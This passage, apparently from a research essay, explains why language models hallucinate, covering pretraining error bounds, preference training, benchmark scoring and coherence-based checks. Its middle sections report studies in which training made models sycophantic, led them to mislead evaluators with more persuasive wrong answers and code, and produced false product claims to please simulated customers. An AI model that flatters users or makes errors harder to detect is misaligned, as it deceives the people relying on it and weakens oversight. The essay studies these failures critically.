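At α = 0 the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. Unless δ is zero, moving α slightly in one direction lowers the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have a small δ if it is trained until the loss stops falling.

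A model with a large δ can avoid errors altogether. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, describes a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. If that answer makes up 1% of the text and the model gives it a probability of 100%, δ is 0.99. The model's classification error is large because it rejects every other valid statement, but δ cancels this, so the minimum error rate is zero.

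A program that only repeats statements from its training data also makes no errors. If 20% of the birthday statements in new text concern people absent from that data, its δ is about 0.20, which again cancels the minimum. But pretraining would never produce either model. This one gives zero probability to true statements that occur in new text, so its loss there is infinite.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calibration means that a model generates statements about as often as they occur in text, at least when they are grouped by the probability the model gives them. Calibration ordinarily means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a model can abstain without giving that up. For example, a model that said it had a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday would be calibrated in the ordinary sense, even though people rarely write such sentences. The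 paper's title can therefore give the wrong impression that a model has to choose between stating truths and expressing its uncertainty accurately.

The theorem's minimum still applies when the training text includes many examples of "I don't know", because a good predictor learns how often the writers abstained rather than when it lacks the answer itself. Suppose one in ten questions about anybody's birthday gets the reply "I don't know". The idealized model in the proof then abstains one time in ten about Einstein, whose birthday it has memorized, and one time in ten about a stranger. The other nine times, it gives a random date for the stranger.

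However, a program that always gave this model's most probable answer, instead of drawing one at random, would give the right date for Einstein and say "I don't know" for the stranger. For Einstein, the right date has a probability of 90%. For the stranger, each date has a probability of 0.9/365, or about 0.25%, while "I don't know" has 10%. Setting a real chatbot's temperature to 0 would not reliably have the same effect, because the chatbot would pick the most probable next token at each step, not the most probable whole answer. Many dates begin with the same token, and their combined probability can exceed that of the first token of "I don't know".

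The theorem therefore puts a minimum on pretrained models' errors about arbitrary facts, but not on the errors of a finished product. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, describes a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The *Nature* paper attributes hallucination to training objectives and to benchmarks that reward guessing, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Training after pretraining can move a model away from the frequencies in its text, and must do so for the model to stop inventing birthdays.

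### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often each fact appeared in the training data and measured how often the models then produced false statements. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, all from the film database IMDb. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

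This confirms the direction of the effect better than its size. At the top of the range, the models hallucinated only half as often as the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is consistent with the theorem because the models' miscalibration also grew as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality term by term, and they report that the strength of each factor varied a good deal between models and datasets. A bigram model can also splice two true statements into a false one, because the film is no longer in its context when it generates the genre. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, though the overall pattern was the same.

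They then trained four existing language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, hometown, college and employer. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns also changed the miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In a dataset where 27.65% of the facts were singletons, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. For the smaller T5 model, miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a particular person's details stayed at about the same level as before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, but hallucination would have stayed high.

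We would expect this from the theorem, because repetition makes the model overconfident about a few facts it has learned well, so it assigns less probability to doubtful ones. But the remedy was unreliable. In both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may insert the repeated facts where they don't belong. A model that mostly outputs the facts it has learned best will make fewer false statements without having learned anything more about the rest.

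### Objections to the assumptions

The original proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, the training text contains no errors, false statements far outnumber true ones, and, after training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true. Errors in the text would probably make the model do worse. Kalai and Vempala concede that several facts per document might help it, because facts that appear together can give clues about each other.

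The last assumption, which they call regularity, is the most doubtful. If someone has lunch at the same café every day, some unseen statements about their lunch on Tuesday are much more likely to be true than others. The proof still works if no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one, and a similar limit applies to how often unseen statements occur in text, but one of the correction terms becomes r times larger. *Innovation* (2026) relaxes the assumption in the same way and also finds that this only worsens the constants in its bounds, in proportion to r.

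But those constants can matter. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the correction at 99% confidence is 0.0003 when r is 1, but 0.3 when r is 1,000, which is enough to cancel a singleton rate of 30%. For birthdays, with only 364 false dates for each true one, the original correction is about 0.8 even when r is 1, so the original bound isn't useful for the birthday example. The 2026 version reduces this correction to 0.005, but does so by assuming that every answer is random and independent of the others.

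Regularity also rules out discovery. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and nearly all of them are false, no method of learning could find new truths among them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) objects that in science, existing results make some untested claims much more plausible than others. It adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data supports but does not settle. If the statements a model generates from this frontier have a 50% chance of being true, it should produce one falsehood for every discovery. If they have a 10% chance, it should produce nine.

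To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a target that dated from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data contained more singletons made more discoveries, and the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. So the tendency to generate unseen statements, which produces false birthdays, can also produce new truths on subjects that have some structure. Their analysis still implies that a model that makes such discoveries will also produce falsehoods. The benefit doesn't extend to birthdays, because a stranger's date of birth has no such structure.

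Models also make errors where the singleton rate is low. Authors publicize their books and articles, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other people's references. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it means that missing facts explain only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database built from the same text.

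The paper shows how a poor model produces errors, using an older kind of program that predicts each word from the two before it. The program has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The pronoun is too far back to affect the prediction, so the program gives both sentences the same ending and must be wrong at least half the time. No amount of true text would fix this, but a better model would. The 2025 version of the paper gives a recent example. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

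## Do preference training and benchmarks reward sounding right?

A pretrained model invents birthdays, and only later training or outside tools can stop it from doing so. Whether later training works depends on which answers judges choose during preference training and how developers score models when comparing them.

### From judges' choices to a trained model

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B:

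P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judges' choices as closely as possible.

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. They also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, which is usually the pretrained model after some training on sample conversations. The quantity they maximise is

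average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. *β-DPO* (2024) gives the exact solution for any one prompt:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives to answer y, and Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities add to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the quantity above shows that π* is the best choice. The quantity becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence of the trained model from π*, so it is highest when the two are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same equation to train a model on the judges' choices without a separate reward model.

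Suppose judges compare a confident false answer with an honest hedge and pick the false answer 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the false answer against the hedge by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is nearly 58. A model that began by giving the false answer 10% of the time and the hedge 90% would end up giving the false answer about 86% of the time. If the judges had preferred the hedge by the same margin, the model would end up giving the false answer about 0.2% of the time.

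So preference training can turn judges' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model, whether the judges favor honesty or bluffing. The size of the effect depends heavily on β, and at β = 1 the odds would rise only 1.5-fold. Real training only approximates the formula, because the reward model learns from a limited number of choices and the language model can't adjust every answer's probability separately.

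### Do judges favour agreement?

The best-studied tendency of this kind is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it had not made on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In these cases the assistants failed to track the truth, because their answers changed with the user's opinion while the facts stayed the same.

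Those assistants are now old, but newer models have had the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

To find out whether judges were responsible, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human choices. They had GPT-4 describe the pairs in terms of 23 features, then measured how much each feature helped to predict the choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. But by the formula above, a shift from 50% to 56% would multiply the odds by 11 at β = 0.1.

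"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also compared persuasive answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions with answers that corrected them. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up.

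Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour agreement on ordinary factual questions. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the rest.

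Their analysis also shows that agreement can win most comparisons and still become less common with training. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine dull corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent one 99% of the time. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward advantage is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1, so training will make agreement less common. This may be why it matters so much whether a correction comes with an explanation.

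A large study from Meta disputes how much of the problem comes from human judges. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreeing with a user is often right, so researchers should count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They graded answers in three datasets of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In many cases, the preference for agreement was strongest where the user was right.

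This is good evidence that people don't simply like flattery, but it is less reassuring about training. When the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, almost the same rate as in the worked example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained on choices about valid claims may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

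The three collections differ most where agreeing with the user is wrong. When prompts made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people preferred agreeable answers by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred less agreeable answers by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that sycophancy would be worst when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. Chatbot Arena's high figure fits this conjecture, since its visitors judge answers to their own questions. But the collections also differ in their topics and instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove the conjecture.

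Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of unwarranted agreement. When an automated judge's grading instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, a small model trained on its grades agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had chosen these values because they thought them likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question, with no further training, led to a larger increase of about 7 points across 14 models.

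Optimising for approval has mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage began, so judges' choices cannot fully explain it.

### More convincing without being more correct

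A model that has learned to make wrong answers look right is harder to notice than one that agrees with a user whose view is known. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check the answers independently. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each argument, or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

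The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, since they had found that their human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. After training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct.

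| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators checked the model's programs at least as carefully after training as before, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the programs' errors had become harder to catch. The programs were harder to read, avoided the errors people usually look for, and often passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing others. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more logically consistent, and the evidence it made up for them was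 more persuasive.

These models had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot misleads a careful reader. When Wen and colleagues used the same optimisation method but rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was the cause of the problem.

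The experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, where training for customer satisfaction weakened the link between a model's information and its claims, is a more extreme case. The model was advising shoppers, and the information concerned whether a product had the feature they wanted. The model claimed that it did in the following shares of cases:

| What the model's information said | Before training | After training |
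|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave to the options to measure what it "believed". Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims, so a systematic liar would score as low as an honest speaker. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The main change was that the model stopped reporting what it had read, not that it became confused about the products. It also made more true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, and these became the most damaging to shoppers' decisions.

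In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers whose satisfaction ratings were used to train the model. It rated each conversation as soon as the conversation ended, before the customer had found out whether the television really had the promised resolution. A reward for immediate satisfaction was almost bound to favour good news, so the experiment shows what such a reward can do, but it is not an estimate of what commercial training does.

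The same researchers then changed only the timing of the ratings. They simulated the purchase, showed the customer how it had turned out, and then asked for the rating. The model trained on these ratings told customers when no product met their requirements. It also did better on TruthfulQA than the model trained on immediate ratings, although the ratings covered only shopping. Preference training improved truthfulness here because the facts could now affect the ratings. Evans and colleagues' finding that chatbots beat base models of similar ability on TruthfulQA suggests that the training of commercial models has also helped overall.

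Checking may not be enough if people prefer a falsehood even when they know it is false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, tested this in four experiments with 300 online workers. In the first, participants chose between an ordinary ChatGPT answer and a copy with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. They preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time. In another, they chose between an answer that admitted ignorance of a recent event and one the instructions described as false. They picked the false answer 70% of the time.

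The first result may have more to do with looks, since participants commented that the unmarked text was neater. The preference also disappeared, at 51% to 49%, when they knew they would have to judge whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true and wait 30 seconds if they judged wrongly. The second preference is harder to dismiss, because it held at 68% under the same conditions. But the participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the information. When asked directly, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence. The study shows that quick choices between answers, the kind much preference training collects, can conflict with what people say they want.

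### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models and between training methods. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better however small p is.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was better, even though it made almost four times as many errors. Its higher accuracy did not reflect greater knowledge, since GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2% when the researchers told both models that only correct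 answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure.

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only when p exceeds the threshold

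t = L/(1 + L)

With no penalty the threshold is 0, and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. An examiner can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for an error.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a benchmark penalises errors without saying so, the model has no information about which threshold applies. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they carry a heavy one.

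### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues examined which scoring rules would favour adopting a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. When the prompt told the models to guess, they picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

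Each cell of the table gives the score without the consistency check, then the score with it. The prompts expressed the penalty of 1 as half a point for abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told of a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
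| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy benchmark, the check lowered every model's score. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14% but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points, and a leaderboard would have shown only the drop in accuracy. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check helped every model, whether or not errors were penalized.

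The models responded to the stated penalty, but not enough. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt mentioned a penalty of 1, and would have scored 0.05 if the researchers had applied that penalty unannounced. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still gave many answers that were less likely to be right than the threshold required. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

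The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward a more cautious system. Kalai and colleagues argue, but did not test, that changing the benchmarks would lead developers to build one, because scores guide their choice of training data, designs and algorithms. Open rubrics also leave out part of what users need. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be, so it has to judge that for itself. And a scoring rule with only three outcomes has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1912", which is neither a firm claim nor an abstention.

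### Have benchmarks changed?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, mostly as they stood in mid-2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. The models are told to give 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer. Automated graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

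Some evaluations now measure more than accuracy. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, though its main score is still accuracy. SimpleQA counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, but developers often quote only the accuracy, as Google did when it announced Gemini 3 in late 2025.

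More hallucination tests would probably not change the incentives much. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests have little effect when hundreds of benchmarks reward guessing, and that developers need to change how the main benchmarks score uncertainty. By early 2026, some companies and benchmarks had added measures that penalise errors, but accuracy was still the usual headline figure.

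## When is coherence evidence of truth?

For many questions, nobody has an answer key to grade a model's answers against. Researchers then often check whether the answers agree with each other, assuming that true answers will agree and false ones will vary. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what such agreement shows, and basic probability theory settles much of the argument.

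### Two coherence theories

The coherence theory of truth holds that a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements. The coherence theory of justification makes the weaker claim that people have good reason to hold beliefs that fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern supporters of this weaker claim typically don't defend the coherence theory of truth.

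If the coherence theory of truth were correct, coherence with the right set of statements would guarantee truth. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that false statements also cohere with some set of statements. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* gives the usual reply, that the set must consist of things people believe, and nobody believes the statements that would cohere with Austen's hanging. But Austen presumably wrote some definite number of sentences on 17 November 1807, and nobody's beliefs favour any particular number. Supporters of the theory have to deny that any statement giving the number is true.

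Brand Blanshard argued that because coherence is our test of truth, truth must consist in coherence. If truth were agreement with the facts, he reasoned, coherence could not be the test, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might not match the facts. Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test never fails. If truth is agreement with the facts, we should expect a good but fallible test to pass a falsehood sometimes.

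The main reason to doubt that coherence is a good test of truth is the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. The biography of the invented chemist is coherent in every detail and false throughout, and somebody could write an equally coherent biography that contradicts it. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations and memories, which amounts to admitting that coherence needs some input from outside.

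### Witnesses who agree

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 how coherence can strengthen such input. When several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement is strong evidence even though each report alone is weak evidence. There are a huge number of false stories they could have told, so they would be unlikely to tell the same one.

Suppose that one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a burglary. Each witness has a 50% chance of having recognised the culprit and naming the right person, and otherwise names one of the 100 at random. If John is guilty, a witness names John with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If John is innocent, the probability is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. One witness who names John therefore raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 50%. If a second witness, who has never spoken to the first, also names John, it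 becomes

(0.01 × 0.505²) / (0.01 × 0.505² + 0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 99%

If the second witness copied the first, the probability stays at about 50%, because the two would have agreed whoever was guilty. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers the probability from 99% to 84%. If both witnesses pick names at random, their agreement leaves the probability at 1%.

Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, disputed this last result in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses supports their story even if none has any credibility to begin with. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is impossible on the standard definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. If one report by itself doesn't change the probability that John is guilty, then the witness is as likely to name John if he is guilty as if he is not. Because the witnesses are independent, we can multiply their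 probabilities to get the probability that both name John. That product is also the same whether or not he is guilty, so hearing both reports doesn't change the probability of his guilt. Michael Huemer, who had given a similar argument in 1997, now rejects these definitions, but most work on the subject still uses them.

However, the witnesses need only a little credibility. If they recognise the culprit one time in ten, a first report raises the probability that John is guilty to 11%, a second to 60% and a third to 95%.

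Lewis's argument also requires mistaken witnesses to name different people. Suppose instead that every witness who saw nothing names the best-known burglar in town. Two independent witnesses who both name this person then raise the probability of guilt from 1% to only about 4%, because they would quite often both do so even if the person were innocent.

### Why more coherence can mean less truth

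It would be convenient if, given independent and partly credible witnesses, the more coherent of two sets of reports were always the more probable. To check this we need a number for coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were unrelated:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

If two witnesses make the same claim A, this measure equals 1/P(A), so agreement on one name out of ten scores 10 and agreement on one out of two scores 2. A rival measure, relative overlap, divides P(A and B) by P(A or B), so every case of complete agreement scores 1.

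Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of this kind can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true. Their theorems assume conditions that favour coherence: the reports are independent, each is somewhat credible by itself, and the sources in the two sets are equally reliable. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who makes them.

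The burglary shows how such a proof works. Two witnesses both name John, and the table gives the probability that they are right.

| Chance that each witness knows the culprit | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

With ten suspects, two guesses are less likely to match, so a match is stronger evidence. But John was also less likely to be guilty to begin with, and this outweighs the stronger evidence when the witnesses rarely know anything. Shogenji's measure ranks the case with ten suspects as more coherent, which is the wrong order for the first row. A measure with the opposite ranking would get the second row wrong. No coherence measure can get both rows right, because it doesn't take the witnesses' reliability as an input.

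Olsson's theorem covers every coherence measure that gives different scores to different pairs of identical reports. Relative overlap gives every such pair a 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bovens and Hartmann's proof covers relative overlap by using sets of three claims. Their proof is also stricter because it holds fixed both the initial probability of the claims and the reliability of the sources.

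The theorems show that higher coherence doesn't always go with higher probability, but it could still usually do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. Contradiction is also more informative than agreement, because two contradictory reports can't both be true, however reliable their sources.

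### Copied documents and repeated samples

The documents that a language model learns from are often not independent witnesses, as Lewis's standard requires. If a thousand websites repeat a mistake from one encyclopedia, they are really one witness, but the training loss counts them a thousand times. The simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues could correct each other because their errors were independent, but this kind of correction failed in Krestnikov's models when every false solution followed the same rule.

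Agreement among a model's answers to the same question can also mislead. In self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues, a program samples many answers from one model and takes the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. The majority of three samples is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples is right 98% of the time. If those percentages are reversed, so that the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2%. So voting removes occasional slips, such as a mistake in one line of arithmetic, but it makes the model's usual errors almost certain.

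The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 has the same limit. The wrong answers that passed it were the ones GPT-5 gave consistently.

An obvious remedy is to poll different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can pick out correct answers better than a process reward model, which is a network trained to grade steps of reasoning. Its analysis identifies the decisive condition as how far the models' errors are uncorrelated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlation. Let N models each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between one model's being right and another's. The share of models that are right then has variance

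[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of models grows. If ρ is 0.25, the result from a hundred models varies about as much as the result from four independent ones, and adding more makes almost no difference.

Models' errors can be highly correlated in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since a user without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best. Still, the models' agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among 15 independent models would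 have been.

### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options, but a model can word the same fact in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* in 2024 that compares meanings. A program samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. In the version described in *HalluScan* (2026), a second model puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

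H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of ten sampled answers to a question about a year of birth is 0 if all ten give the same year, 0.50 if eight give 1912 and two give 1915, and 2.30 if all ten differ (using natural logarithms). *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) explains the idea behind this measure, which is that an uncertain model is more likely to produce answers with different meanings. This should work well for a stranger's birthday, because a model with no information spreads its guesses over many dates.

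Coherence fails as evidence of truth when a model makes the same mistake each time. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model asked "What is a third divided by a half?" The model kept taking "a third" to be 3 and answering 6, so the semantic entropy was 0, but the right answer is two-thirds. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, a model's answers were wrong on nearly half of the questions where they all agreed.

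Models can be consistently wrong even when they have the correct information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found many false answers with low semantic entropy on such questions. *HACK* (2025) found more of these confident errors at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as expected, since a lower temperature makes a model's answers more alike whether or not they are right.

A related measure in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tended to score wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones on questions about citations, so the citations had to be looked up instead. If a model is trained to decline questions it can't answer, entropy alone also can't distinguish its refusals from correct answers, because a consistent "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a consistent correct answer.

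High semantic entropy is a useful warning, since answers that contradict each other can't all be right. A low value is much weaker reassurance, because it shows only that the model will keep giving the same answer. How often that answer is true depends on the subject and the model.

### Labels that predict each other

Semantic entropy looks at answers to one question. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) looks at thousands of questions together and relies mainly on mutual support. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used it to have a pretrained model label claims as true or false with no human labels to learn from. A program searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

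score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

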